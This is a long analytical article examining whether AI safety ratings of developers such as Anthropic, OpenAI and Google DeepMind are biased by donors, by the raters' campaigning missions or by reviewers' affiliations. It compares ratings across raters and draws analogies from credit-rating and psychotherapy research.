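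Coefficient Giving's only documented grants to the raters came before Karnofsky joined Anthropic, so his job there can't explain them. His marriage predates the job and might have mattered earlier, but FLI wasn't rating developers then. According to secondary reports, Coefficient Giving is also one of SaferAI's undisclosed donors. If so, the question would become more serious, and it would matter when Coefficient Giving gave and whether anyone close to Anthropic had a say.

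Karnofsky has acknowledged that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community." People who attend the same conferences and marry one another's colleagues may find it unpleasant to give a harsh grade, and refusing donations would do little to change that.

### The Center for AI Safety against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, which doesn't publish grades, provides the best evidence that investors in Anthropic tolerate criticism of the company. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organized by the center called Anthropic "not a safe AI company," The Next Web reported. The signers object that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. By the organizers' count, more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

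SFF's list shows about $7.6 million from Tallinn since 2023 for the Center for AI Safety and its separate Action Fund, not counting the 2026 matching pledge. His 2023 biography lists him as a board member of the center. The center also got nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It had thus taken large sums from two early investors in Anthropic, but it attacked the company when bad publicity could have cost them most.

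This statement shows that money from Anthropic's investors does not reliably prevent criticism of Anthropic. It is less decisive about subtler effects. Tallinn's support for the center had already fallen from $5.1 million in 2024 to $135,000 and a conditional pledge in 2026, so the center had less to lose. A large campaign group can also risk a donor's anger more easily than a rater with one employee. SFF had announced its 2026 main round before the statement came out. The next round will be a better test of whether Tallinn objects, although a smaller grant could have many other causes.

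The statement is also evidence about the motive that critics attribute to Tallinn, who has a lot of money in Anthropic. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day even though well-known scientists had just called the company unsafe. They might have risen further without the statement, but it did no visible damage. A few percentage points on SaferAI's scorecard would presumably matter to investors even less, so a rater's grade is a poor way for Tallinn to increase the value of his investment.

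### Guessing what a donor would like

A rater might soften a grade to please a donor who never asked for it and never learns of it. For example, a researcher who has spent months applying for money could start to find one developer's excuses slightly more convincing than another's. Grant lists and conflict-of-interest policies wouldn't reveal this, and the rater might not notice it either.

Future donors may create more of this pressure than present ones. InternetUA reported that the shares of Anthropic's seven co-founders were worth a little over $160 billion at the close of the first trading day. Their pledge to give away 80% would come to about $128 billion, more than a hundred times what Coefficient Giving may spend on AI safety this year. Anthropic's 5,300 employees have also become much richer, and some have promised shares to charity, with the company matching their gifts. Anthropic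 has committed 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, which will consider large donations to nonprofits.

Much of this money may go to fighting disease and poverty or to helping workers who lose their jobs to AI. Dario Amodei says he isn't an effective altruist, though he has pledged part of his income through an organization linked to the movement. But a small rater looking for funds in 2027 will know that some of the richest potential donors in its field own Anthropic stock. Unless it refuses their money in advance, it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

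One way to look for donor influence is to compare FLI's December 2025 index, published a month before Fortune reported the founders' pledge, with its July 2026 edition. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI grew by 0.02 points between the two, which is far too little to suggest favoritism, and changes to the panel and indicators make the editions harder to compare. FLI is also the rater least likely to be swayed by this money, because it has its own funds and refuses Anthropic's.

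AI Lab Watch would have been a better test of donor influence if Stein-Perlman had not rebuilt the scorecard in 2025. Stein-Perlman began scoring developers without any funding in 2024, then received money from a process financed by an Anthropic investor. If Anthropic's lead over the other developers had widened after the grant, that would have been a warning sign, but a change in the scores could now reflect the new criteria instead.

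### What happened when raters had owners

The evidence from finance is cleaner, because several rating agencies often grade the same company, and some agencies' owners hold shares in companies the agencies grade.

In *Large Shareholders and Credit Ratings* (2017), Simi Kedia, Shivaram Rajgopal and Xing Zhou compared Moody's ratings with those of its competitor S&P. Between 2001 and 2010, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors owned large stakes in Moody's and also invested in companies whose bonds it rated. Moody's was more favorable, relative to S&P, toward companies in which these two shareholders had important investments.

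The comparison with S&P addresses the possibility that Berkshire Hathaway is simply good at picking sound companies, which would deserve high ratings from everyone. If so, S&P should rate them highly too, and the difference between the agencies should stay the same. Moody's could still have known something about these companies that S&P didn't, so the result is strong evidence of favoritism but not proof.

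*The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, by Dragon Yongjun Tang, Jiali Yan and Yaqiong Yao, found a similar pattern in ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices. Companies that shared a large shareholder with the rating agency tended to receive higher scores. ESG ratings are closer to AI safety grades than credit ratings are, since they also combine many different practices and rely heavily on what companies disclose. A credit rating can eventually be checked against whether the borrower repaid, but an AI safety grade has no comparable test short of a disaster.

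Like Berkshire Hathaway, Tallinn has money in a company that the raters grade, but his relation to the raters is different. An owner shares in a rater's profits and can vote to replace the people who run it, and the managers may know what the owner holds without being told. Tallinn gets no profit from any rater, and he is not known to have a vote at any rater that needs his money. He has a vote at FLI, which doesn't need his money, while SaferAI and AI Lab Watch have needed his money but are not known to have given him a vote.

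The financial stakes also differ. A better credit rating lets a company borrow more cheaply, so its shareholders benefit almost automatically. A better safety grade might help Anthropic win customers or avoid regulation, but the link is much less direct. The studies show that raters can favor companies connected to people with power over the raters, even in an established, regulated industry, but not how large the effect would be for a donor who pays through a panel of assessors.

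To repeat the Moody's study for AI safety, researchers would need a rater that Tallinn hasn't funded to play the role of S&P, but he has given money to all four. They can only compare a rater that has recently depended on him more with one that has depended on him less. SaferAI, which has received his money since 2022, puts Anthropic one percentage point ahead of OpenAI, or 4% of the range between its highest and lowest scores. FLI, which is funded by its endowment, puts Anthropic ahead by 0.38 points, or 16% of its range. Differences in method could easily explain FLI's larger gap, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if Tallinn's grants led raters to favor Anthropic.

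## Does a campaigning mission change the grades?

FLI campaigns harder than any other rater and doesn't depend on outside donors, so its cause is a likelier source of bias than its funding. The cause could lead FLI to lower every grade, or to favor developers that support its policies over those that oppose them. It might instead affect only the choice of criteria, in which case each grade could be right on those criteria and still mislead readers about safety in general.

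Favoritism toward allies is the easiest to check, because two developers' relations with FLI changed in the autumn of 2025, between two editions of the index. Z.ai's chief executive signed FLI's Superintelligence Statement, according to the FLI press release *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). OpenAI sent FLI a subpoena. Between July and December, Z.ai's score rose from 0.62 to 1.12. This doesn't look like a reward for signing, because DeepSeek's score rose more, from 0.37 to 1.02, and the press release mentions no signature from anyone there. OpenAI's score also rose, from 2.10 to 2.31, and its grade improved from a C to a C+.

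FLI grades developers on their lobbying, so opposing the laws it supports can lower their scores slightly. In July 2025, lobbying was one of five governance indicators, and governance was one of six domains. If reviewers weighed the five indicators equally, moving from an F to an A on lobbying would add about 0.13 to a developer's overall score.

### Five developers and four raters

Finding a bias against the whole industry requires a rater that doesn't campaign. The closest is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, risk testing and the use of their models. It measures openness rather than safety, though the other raters also reward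 openness.

The Stanford index is an imperfect control. Its makers have no known lobbying or advertising campaign, but Stanford University (2025) presented the results as evidence of an "urgent need for policy interventions". Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores, and a colleague reviewed Klyman's contributions. The 2025 edition's funders are unconfirmed and may overlap with those of the other raters.

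Only five developers appear in all four ratings. The table uses the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), SaferAI's scores from Stelling and colleagues' paper, and the AI Lab Watch (2025) scorecard as of July 13. The Stanford scores come from AIgazine, a news site, for four of the five developers and from Wan and colleagues for xAI. Stanford rated Google as a whole.

| Developer | FLI, July 2025 | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Stanford, December 2025 |
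|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (1st) | 34% (1st) | 27% (1st) | 46 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (2nd) | 33% (2nd) | 17% (3rd) | 35 (3rd) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (3rd) | 20% (4th) | 21% (2nd) | 41 (2nd) |
| xAI | 1.23 (4th) | 16% (5th) | 3% (5th) | 14 (5th) |
| Meta | 1.06 (5th) | 21% (3rd) | 5% (4th) | 31 (4th) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. The formula is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of developers and S is the sum of the squared differences between each developer's two ranks. With five developers, it simplifies to 1 − S/20. FLI and Stanford both put Anthropic first and differ by one place on each of the other four, so S is 4 and the correlation is 0.8.

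AI Lab Watch and Stanford rank the developers in exactly the same order, a correlation of 1. SaferAI's ranking has a correlation of 0.7 with each of the other three. FLI campaigns the most, but its ranking is closer to Stanford's than SaferAI's is. One would not expect this if campaigning distorted the rankings.

However, five developers is a very small sample. Of the 120 possible orders, eight agree with Stanford's at least as well as FLI's does, so a random order would do as well one time in 15. Small differences in score also have a large effect. If SaferAI had scored Google DeepMind two percentage points higher, DeepMind would have ranked above Meta, and SaferAI's correlation with Stanford would have risen from 0.7 to 0.9.

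### What agreement on the order leaves open

A rank correlation doesn't measure how high or low the scores are, so it can reveal favoritism between developers but not the harshness toward all of them that FLI's critics mostly have in mind.

The four raters are also not fully independent of one another. Tallinn has funded three of them, and SaferAI's analysis supplied the evidence for a sixth of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) July 2025 score. FLI also used two safety benchmarks, HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, from the Stanford center that hosts the transparency index, so even the control shares some evidence with FLI. All four raters rely heavily on what developers publish, so one exaggerated technical report could mislead them all.

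Anthropic's first place has somewhat better support than the rest of the order. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Google, OpenAI and Meta wrote their own transparency reports for the Stanford index, while the Stanford team had to write Anthropic's and xAI's. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports generally scored considerably higher, yet Anthropic led these five without doing so. FLI and its donors evidently didn't invent Anthropic's lead on openness. But openness is only part of what FLI grades, and three companies that it doesn't grade (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) scored well above Anthropic on the Stanford index.

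### Is FLI harsher than the others?

FLI, which campaigns, gives the five developers the highest marks, and AI Lab Watch, which had no campaign, gives them the lowest. If campaigning made raters harsher, the order should be reversed. Their average is 1.76 at FLI, or 41% of the 4.3 points for an A+, compared with 33% at Stanford, 25% at SaferAI and 15% at AI Lab Watch.

This is weak evidence that FLI is lenient, because the scales mean different things. A C is nearly half the maximum on FLI's scale, and most readers take it as mediocre. SaferAI gives 50% on a criterion only for "decent information" and partial implementation. AI Lab Watch bases about half of its score on preparation for dangers from more capable future systems, such as models that scheme against their developers or theft by the best-equipped governments. None of the five scored above 26% in any of those categories.

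Comparing FLI's grades across editions avoids the problem of raters using different scales, though FLI's panels and indicators also change. In the first index, from December 2024, Anthropic got a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a D+, xAI got a D- and Meta got an F, according to the United Nations University. By July 2025 all five had better grades. The seven developers that FLI has graded in every edition since July 2025 averaged 1.40 that month, 1.64 in December 2025 and 1.47 in July 2026.

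The average grade rose in the December edition, the first after FLI called for a ban on superintelligence. It fell in the July 2026 edition, the first after FLI began its advertising campaign, but xAI and DeepSeek account for nearly all of that fall. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each lost less than a tenth of a point, and Meta gained. If FLI had grown more hostile to the whole industry, the decline would probably have been more even. However, this comparison cannot detect a bias that already existed in 2024 and never changed.

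Scores can also fall steeply without any campaign. The average score in Stanford's index dropped from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team had added indicators and decided to "raise the bar for several indicators". The team also rated several companies for the first time. Meta's score fell by 29 points, partly because Meta disclosed less, but readers can't tell from the two scores how much of the drop that accounts for.

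### Where FLI's panel sets the bar

FLI's reviewers grade against absolute standards, not on a curve, so every developer can fail at once. Whether a developer deserves an F depends on how much safety the reviewers require.

In the press release by Cumming, one of the reviewers, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, asks for proof that developers can keep the annual risk of losing control of AI below one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. He says the companies instead admit the risk could be one in ten or even one in three. If one in ten covers a whole century, the annual risk would be about one in a thousand, which is 100,000 times Russell's limit. No developer could come near a passing grade by that standard, and small improvements would hardly matter.

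FLI's stated method doesn't include Russell's figure, and other reviewers may apply lower standards. But Russell's reasoning is close to FLI's politics. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that Tegmark wants "an FDA for AI", in which companies would have to convince experts that a model is safe before selling it. Both Tegmark and Russell put the burden of proof on the developer. Someone who thinks advanced AI resembles a nuclear reactor will accept this far more readily than someone who thinks it resembles ordinary software, so the two could agree on every fact in the grading sheets and still give different grades.

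The bar probably matters most in existential safety, where no developer got better than a D in July 2025. A reader who rejects that domain can remove it and recalculate most overall grades, because FLI's published letters give a narrow range for each domain score. The ranking would stay the same, but Anthropic would rise from a C+ (2.64) to a B- (about 2.9), OpenAI from a C to a C+, and xAI from a D to a D+. Google DeepMind would keep its C-, Meta its D and DeepSeek its F. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) would be on the border between an F and a D-.

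FLI's central worry therefore lowers the grades by a third of a point or less, which could change some headlines but doesn't explain why most developers did badly. The same reviewers also set separate standards for the other five domains.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offers another explanation for the Chinese developers' grades. It calls its method "rather Western-centric" because the method rewards companies for regulating themselves and sharing information, while China relies more on state rules. The idea that FLI's wish for binding laws drives the grades is hard to reconcile with the results, because DeepSeek and Zhipu AI worked under more binding rules than their American competitors and were the only two to fail.

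### SaferAI's downgrades of Anthropic

SaferAI's advocacy is narrower than FLI's, and its effect on the scores is easier to trace. SaferAI wants companies to define measurable danger thresholds and say in advance what they will do when they reach them. It has lowered Anthropic's score twice, from 2.2 to 1.7 out of 5.

The first downgrade came after Anthropic revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024. SaferAI objected that Anthropic had replaced precisely defined thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions. In its view, Anthropic was asking the public to trust the company instead of making commitments that outsiders could verify. Anthropic may have had good reasons to want more flexibility, since it is hard to write exact rules for abilities that no model has yet. But the new text was less specific, as anyone could confirm by comparing it with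 the old one.

The second drop is harder to interpret because SaferAI changed its method. In 2024 it counted all public documents, including research papers and reports on individual models, but it now counts only the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues mention that Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, a search for unforeseen dangers, in a 2022 paper. Under the new rules a developer gets no credit for such work unless its framework commits to it, so Anthropic could have lost points without weakening anything.

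The change of method may also have hurt Google DeepMind, which had twice Meta's score in 2024 but fell behind it in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Meta had improved in the meantime, which could also explain the reversal.

SaferAI's cause clearly shapes its criteria, but that would be unfair to Anthropic only if SaferAI applied them unevenly. It also took points off Google DeepMind and xAI for the same fault. Google DeepMind's old framework gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a danger sign, while the new one mentions only a substantial acceleration. xAI's draft framework said what the company "would" do, and the final version often says "may" instead.

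Stelling and colleagues had finished their assessment when Anthropic dropped its pause promise in February 2026, so they did not score the new version. They credited Anthropic with explaining the change at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done for theirs. The response of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is more telling, since a pause was its best-known demand. FLI told Anthropic to reverse the change, yet Anthropic's overall score fell by only 0.01. Improvements elsewhere may have offset a penalty, but FLI evidently did not use the change to bring Anthropic's grade down.

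### What research on committed evaluators suggests

Psychotherapy researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. Researchers who run trials comparing two therapies often invented, teach or practice one of them, and a preference for that therapy is called researcher allegiance. *Researcher Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research* (Munder et al., 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of about 0.26 between researchers' allegiance and trial results. Allegiance is therefore associated with roughly 7% of the variation in outcomes, a moderate effect. The correlation also depended on whether the meta-analysts believed in allegiance bias, which is a concern for anyone looking for bias in AI ratings.

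Researchers' allegiance to a therapy can predict a study's results even when the therapies compared appear to work about equally well. In an earlier meta-analysis, from 2012, Munder and colleagues examined 29 comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, and allegiance explained 12% of the variation in results. If researchers merely favored the therapies that work better, allegiance should not have predicted these results. FLI could make a similar argument, that it campaigns against the developers because they are unsafe.

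Sincere, qualified people can lean toward the answer they expect even in a controlled trial, so AI raters might too. If anything, letter grades should be more vulnerable than patients' symptoms, because they are entirely matters of judgment. But the size of the effect doesn't transfer. A therapy researcher favors one treatment over another and can influence the result by training one group of therapists better. FLI doesn't run the developers' safety programs, and its cause sets it against all the developers rather than in favor of one. The 2012 test also can't be repeated on AI developers, because that would require a group already known to be equally safe.

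Political scientists have found a different distortion in the scores that American interest groups give to legislators. A group picks perhaps 20 votes and reports how often each legislator took its side. In *Artificial Extremism in Interest Group Ratings* (1992), James Snyder showed that if the chosen votes all divide the legislature near the middle, such ratings can make legislators look more extreme than they are, even when the group counts every vote honestly.

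Suppose legislators' views run from 0 to 10, and the dividing line on every vote the group picks falls between 4 and 6. A legislator at 3.5 then votes against the group every time and scores 0%, while one at 6.5 votes with it every time and scores 100%. Both are moderates, but they get the same scores as legislators at 0 and 10. The scores don't reflect how much the two moderates have in common because the group left out votes on which nearly everyone agreed.

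FLI chooses its indicators partly for "high signal value", meaning that they reveal substantive differences between companies. This is sensible for a ranking, but it carries the risk that Snyder described. If Alder, one of the invented developers, follows 14 of 20 safety practices and Birch follows ten of those 14, they score 70% and 50% on the full list. A rater that keeps only the four practices on which they differ will give them 100% and 0%.

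The gaps between FLI's actual grades can't be this inflated, because its reviewers give partial credit and several indicators cover things that most developers do badly. But the grades may still overstate the distance between its top three developers and the rest. Leaving out what every developer does would also lower all the grades, and leaving out what none of them does would raise them. Snyder's argument therefore gives reason to expect that a campaigning rater's choice of criteria can mislead readers even if every grade is honest, but not that the rater will be too harsh overall.

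### Regrading without the mission

None of these comparisons can settle whether FLI's grades are too low, because no rater has a scale that everyone accepts. FLI's ranking of the developers is easier to defend, because the raters agree on it fairly well and no sign of favoritism toward FLI's allies or revenge on its opponents has turned up.

A direct test would have people who don't share FLI's mission grade the same evidence. FLI has published its grading sheets, so outsiders could run this test without its help. They would remove the developers' names and FLI's explanations of why each indicator matters, then give the sheets to people who assess safety professionally but have no stake in AI policy, such as auditors from aviation or banking. These graders would use FLI's written grading scales. FLI's panel gave the nine developers an average of 1.27 in July 2026. If the new graders averaged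 1.8, about half a grade would come from who did the grading. If they also averaged about 1.3, the panel's convictions would not explain the low grades.

Even then, FLI's choice of indicators might be slanted, because the outsiders would still be using its list. To check for that, a second group could grade the safety frameworks by someone else's criteria. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose seven criteria with 21 indicators and grades from A to F. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in the same field as the raters, but they published the rubric in September 2024, before FLI had graded anyone. The rubric covers only one of FLI's six domains.

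Hiding the developers' identities would be the hardest part. A grader who reads about a Responsible Scaling Policy will know that it belongs to Anthropic, and removing every such clue might also remove the evidence. The organizers could ask each grader to guess the developer afterward, then check whether those who guessed correctly had graded differently from the others.

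## Do the reviewers' own ties affect the grades?

FLI's reviewers decide what earns each grade, so their jobs, grants and causes could affect the index as much as FLI's do. Five of the seven who graded the July 2026 edition work at institutions that have received money through SFF. Reviewer Sneha Revanur's group campaigns for AI laws and has clashed publicly with OpenAI. Reviewers' past work for the rated companies is harder to trace. Because the scores are averaged, one biased reviewer probably didn't move them far, but averaging doesn't correct for a bias the whole panel shares.

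### Eleven reviewers over four editions

Eleven people have graded for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) since 2024. The table shows the posts that FLI lists for the current panel and, for the four who have left, the posts they held when they last served.

| Reviewer | Main posts | Editions |
|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | University of Montreal; Mila; founder of Evitable | All four |
| Tegan Maharaj | HEC Montréal; Mila | All four |
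| Sneha Revanur | President of Encode | All four |
| Stuart Russell | UC Berkeley; director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI | All four |
| Sharon Li | University of Wisconsin–Madison | Winter 2025, Summer 2026 |
| Yi Zeng | Renmin University; Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Winter 2025, Summer 2026 |
| Robert Trager | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative; Centre for the Governance of AI | Summer 2026 |
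| Jessica Newman | AI Security Initiative, UC Berkeley | 2024, Summer 2025, Winter 2025 |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT | Summer 2025, Winter 2025 |
| Yoshua Bengio | University of Montreal; founder of Mila | 2024 |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Carnegie Mellon University | 2024 |

Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell have served on every panel. They were four of the six reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) and four of the seven in July 2026. If these four share a leaning, comparing editions won't reveal it, because it would be present in all of them.

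The reviewers used to have closer ties to one another. When the Future of Life Institute announced the first grades in 2024, Bengio, Krueger and Maharaj all belonged to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Russell and Newman both worked at Berkeley, and Krueger was also a core member of Russell's center there. Since then, Li, Zeng and Trager have joined the panel from Wisconsin, Beijing and Oxford.

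The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page lists none of the eleven reviewers among its directors and staff. The page doesn't name outside advisers, so a reviewer could still have a looser connection to the institute.

### Work for the companies they grade

FLI's biographies of the current panel mention no job, internship or grant from any of the nine developers. This is weak evidence that the reviewers have no such ties, because each biography is a single paragraph, mostly about current posts and prizes. Summer jobs at Google and research gifts from Meta are common in machine learning, but such a short biography would rarely include them. Trager's biography comes closest to disclosing a tie. He "regularly advises government and industry leaders", but FLI doesn't identify the companies or say whether they pay him.

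FLI asks developers about the financial and governance ties of their outside testers. It publishes nothing comparable about its own reviewers.

Such ties appear to be common among AI academics. For *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla searched the CVs of AI professors at four North American universities, including Berkeley. Of those whose funding they could trace, 58% had received money from a large technology company. Among professors who worked on AI ethics, 97% had some financial tie, counting past jobs and internships. If the 58% figure applied to FLI's panel, three or four of its six academics would have taken company money at some point. The real number may be lower, since FLI says it looked for people without conflicts of interest, and Trager and Zeng work outside North America.

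Two former reviewers, Hadfield-Menell and Kasirzadeh, had an indirect tie to Google. Both held fellowships from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of Wendy Schmidt and her husband Eric, Google's former chief executive. Like Tallinn, Eric Schmidt is a donor whose fortune is connected to a rated company.

A reviewer's experience inside a developer can make a grade more or less accurate. A former employee may know how much testing really happens in the last week before a release, or whether the safety committee has ever stopped one. This helps an index that has to assume the developers' official reports are truthful. But the same person may still have friends or shares there, or may have left after a quarrel. Loyalty would raise the grade and resentment would lower it, so readers couldn't tell which way to correct the grade just from knowing that a reviewer once worked at OpenAI. It would help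 more to know how the reviewer left and whether they still own shares.

Krueger could have gained some of this knowledge without working for a developer. He was a founding research director of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

Professors also have ties through the people they train. *People*, a list from Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, includes a former research fellow who moved to Google DeepMind. Former colleagues at a company can explain how it works internally. But a professor who hopes to place more young researchers there has some reason not to embarrass the company, though keeping the grades confidential makes this reason easier to ignore.

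### Campaigners on the panel

Revanur has the clearest conflict of interest because she grades both Anthropic and OpenAI. Her group, Encode, worked on SB 53, the California bill that Anthropic endorsed, and in 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the group for its private communications.

FLI says it chose reviewers for their "absence of conflicts of interest". Revanur has a conflict in Dennis Thompson's sense, which does not depend on how fairly she grades. FLI may be using the phrase more narrowly, to mean financial ties to the developers. The published scores contain no sign of retaliation, since OpenAI's score rose by 0.21 in the next edition after the subpoenas.

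The Future of Life Institute wrote in 2025 that Krueger tries to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI through research, education, outreach, governance and advocacy. He initiated the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk and has since founded Evitable.

The Future of Life Institute published its July 2026 grades alongside a remark by Krueger that the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "is scandalous". It also included Russell's statement that developers were planning to release new systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. In Cumming's press release for the December 2025 edition, Maharaj described chatbots that spy on users and encourage children to kill themselves.

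These remarks came out with the grades, so they could be conclusions from the evidence. But Krueger, Maharaj and Russell had written an academic article with Bengio on managing extreme risks from AI before the first index appeared. Axios named the same three as panel members who share significant concerns about advanced AI. They already had a view of the danger, as most experts on a subject do. A cancer specialist who has campaigned against smoking can still read an X-ray accurately, but grading a company's plan for controlling superhuman AI leaves much more room for opinion because nobody has seen such a plan succeed or fail.

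Zeng's ties are to public institutions in Beijing. He is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and directs a laboratory on safe AI. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed him as a member of China's national committee on AI governance. Three of the nine developers are Chinese. A reviewer who helps shape China's AI policy may give companies more credit for following it. This could correct or overcorrect the Western slant that FLI sees in its own method.

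### Grants from the same donors

FLI's endowment protects it from donor pressure, but doesn't protect the reviewers' workplaces. The table shows funding that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for institutions connected to the current panel. All of it came from Tallinn except $250,000 from Jed McCaleb.

| Reviewer | Recipient | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Krueger | His research group at Cambridge | $1,000,000 (2021) |
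| Krueger, Maharaj | Mila, for a program called Safe AI for Humanity | $4,000,000 (2024) |
| Revanur | Encode | $50,000 (2024); $516,000 (2025) |
| Russell | Center for Human-Compatible AI, including grants through a partner charity and for one of its researchers | $779,000 (2020); $2,195,000 (2021–2023) |
| Trager | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $311,000 (2025) |
| Trager | Centre for the Governance of AI | $612,000, plus up to $970,000 in matching pledges (2025–2026) |
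| Li, Zeng | None identified | |

These grants total about $9.5 million, excluding matching pledges, roughly ten times what SFF has recommended for SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and The Midas Project together. SFF also recommended $309,000 for Li's university in 2022, but its list doesn't name a research group, so the money may have nothing to do with her.

Grant size is a poor guide to how much each reviewer depends on Tallinn. Krueger's Cambridge grant names him, but he has since moved to Montreal. Mila, which received $4 million, is a large institute, and its two reviewers may have received none of the money. Encode depends more on the money because it has only three employees, and $516,000 would pay each of them about $170,000 for a year. It isn't among the grantees in SFF's main 2026 round, so it may also be looking for its next donor.

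Andrew Critch, who set up SFF with Tallinn's support, also works part-time at Russell's center, and $898,000 of the center's money was for his work.

If these grants influenced anyone, it is not obvious whether they raised or lowered the grades. Tallinn owns shares in Anthropic, but he also pays for campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. A reviewer who wanted to please him could as easily grade every developer harshly as favor Anthropic. Revanur's ties are less ambiguous because they would mostly incline her to favor Anthropic. Encode's largest recorded donor owns part of Anthropic, Anthropic supported Encode's bill, and Encode's dispute is with the company in second place.

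FLI itself gave $23,000 to one reviewer's institution, Mila, in SFF's 2024 round on chip security. That is far too little to matter much. But FLI makes most of its grants outside SFF, so SFF's list can't show whether FLI also supports Encode, Berkeley or Oxford.

### The Anthropic researcher at SaferAI

SaferAI has no outside panel, so its advisers on method are the nearest equivalent. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unnamed Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its ratings method. The claim is plausible but unconfirmed without SaferAI's own account of the role, and the newsletter gets several other details about SaferAI wrong.

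If the report is right, the adviser might simply tell SaferAI which safeguards are practical, something few outsiders know. An adviser could also steer the criteria toward things Anthropic already does. It wouldn't take much to change the winner, because Anthropic leads OpenAI by only one percentage point, and a much better mark on a single criterion can add two points.

The known history gives little support to the suspicion that reviewers' ties affect the grades. SaferAI's decision to count only safety frameworks could only have reduced the credit Anthropic received. SaferAI also publishes its reasons for each score, so readers can look for criteria that seem to favor Anthropic. They would have more trouble noticing a criterion that SaferAI dropped or left out at the adviser's suggestion.

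SaferAI also has a distant link to FLI's panel through GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Malcolm Murray, SaferAI's head of research, is listed as a GovAI affiliate, and Trager leads GovAI's work on international governance. SaferAI supplied evidence for FLI's safety frameworks domain. If Trager graded that domain, he was partly judging material from an organization whose head of research is affiliated with his own center. Such links are common in a small field, but this one makes the two ratings a little less independent of each other.

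### How far one reviewer can move the average

The seven reviewers' grades count equally, so a reviewer who grades a developer a full point too high in every domain raises its score by 1/7, or 0.14. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38. For favoritism to produce that lead, nearly three reviewers (0.38 × 7 = 2.66) would each have had to grade Anthropic a full point too high in every domain. A reviewer who did so in only one domain would add just 0.02.

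A sufficiently hostile reviewer could have produced the whole gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. If one of the seven reviewers gave OpenAI an F in all six domains, the other six must have averaged 2.28 × 7/6 = 2.66, which is exactly Anthropic's score. But that would have required six straight Fs for a company that the other reviewers rated level with the leader, and FLI's staff would have noticed.

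These figures are approximate because, according to the Future of Life Institute, not every reviewer grades every domain, and the index doesn't show how many reviewers graded each one. If every domain had three graders, each would have a third of the weight. A reviewer who graded a developer one letter too high or too low in all six domains could then move its overall score by 0.33, nearly the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

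The same arithmetic can test whether Zeng alone could have raised DeepSeek's score. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave DeepSeek 0.37 in July 2025 and 1.02 in December, when Zeng and Li joined the panel. If all eight reviewers graded every domain and the other seven still averaged 0.37, Zeng would have had to give DeepSeek 8 × 1.02 − 7 × 0.37 = 5.57. An A+ is 4.3, so the others' average must have risen too, perhaps because FLI gave the panel a summary of China's AI regulations or because DeepSeek had improved. If only four reviewers graded each domain, however, a 2.97 from Zeng would have been enough. In July 2026 DeepSeek fell back to 0.47 with Zeng still on the panel, so his presence evidently didn't guarantee it a good grade.

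The change in reviewers after the December 2025 edition offers another test. Hadfield-Menell and Newman left, and Trager joined. If the two who left had each graded Anthropic a full point above the other six, and Trager had agreed with those six, Anthropic's score should have dropped by 0.25, but it dropped by 0.01. Unless new evidence offset the change in reviewers, the two probably hadn't graded Anthropic unusually generously. This test can't detect favoritism among the six who stayed.

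### A leaning the panel shares

Averaging grades reduces error when reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose Alder, one of the invented developers, deserves a 2.5, and seven reviewers misjudge it by +0.6, −0.5, +0.3, −0.4, +0.2, −0.3 and +0.1. The errors add up to zero, so the average is exactly 2.5, even though every reviewer was wrong. Now suppose all seven also think the industry is reckless and each take off another 0.4. The average falls to 2.1, and adding seven more reviewers with the same outlook would not correct it.

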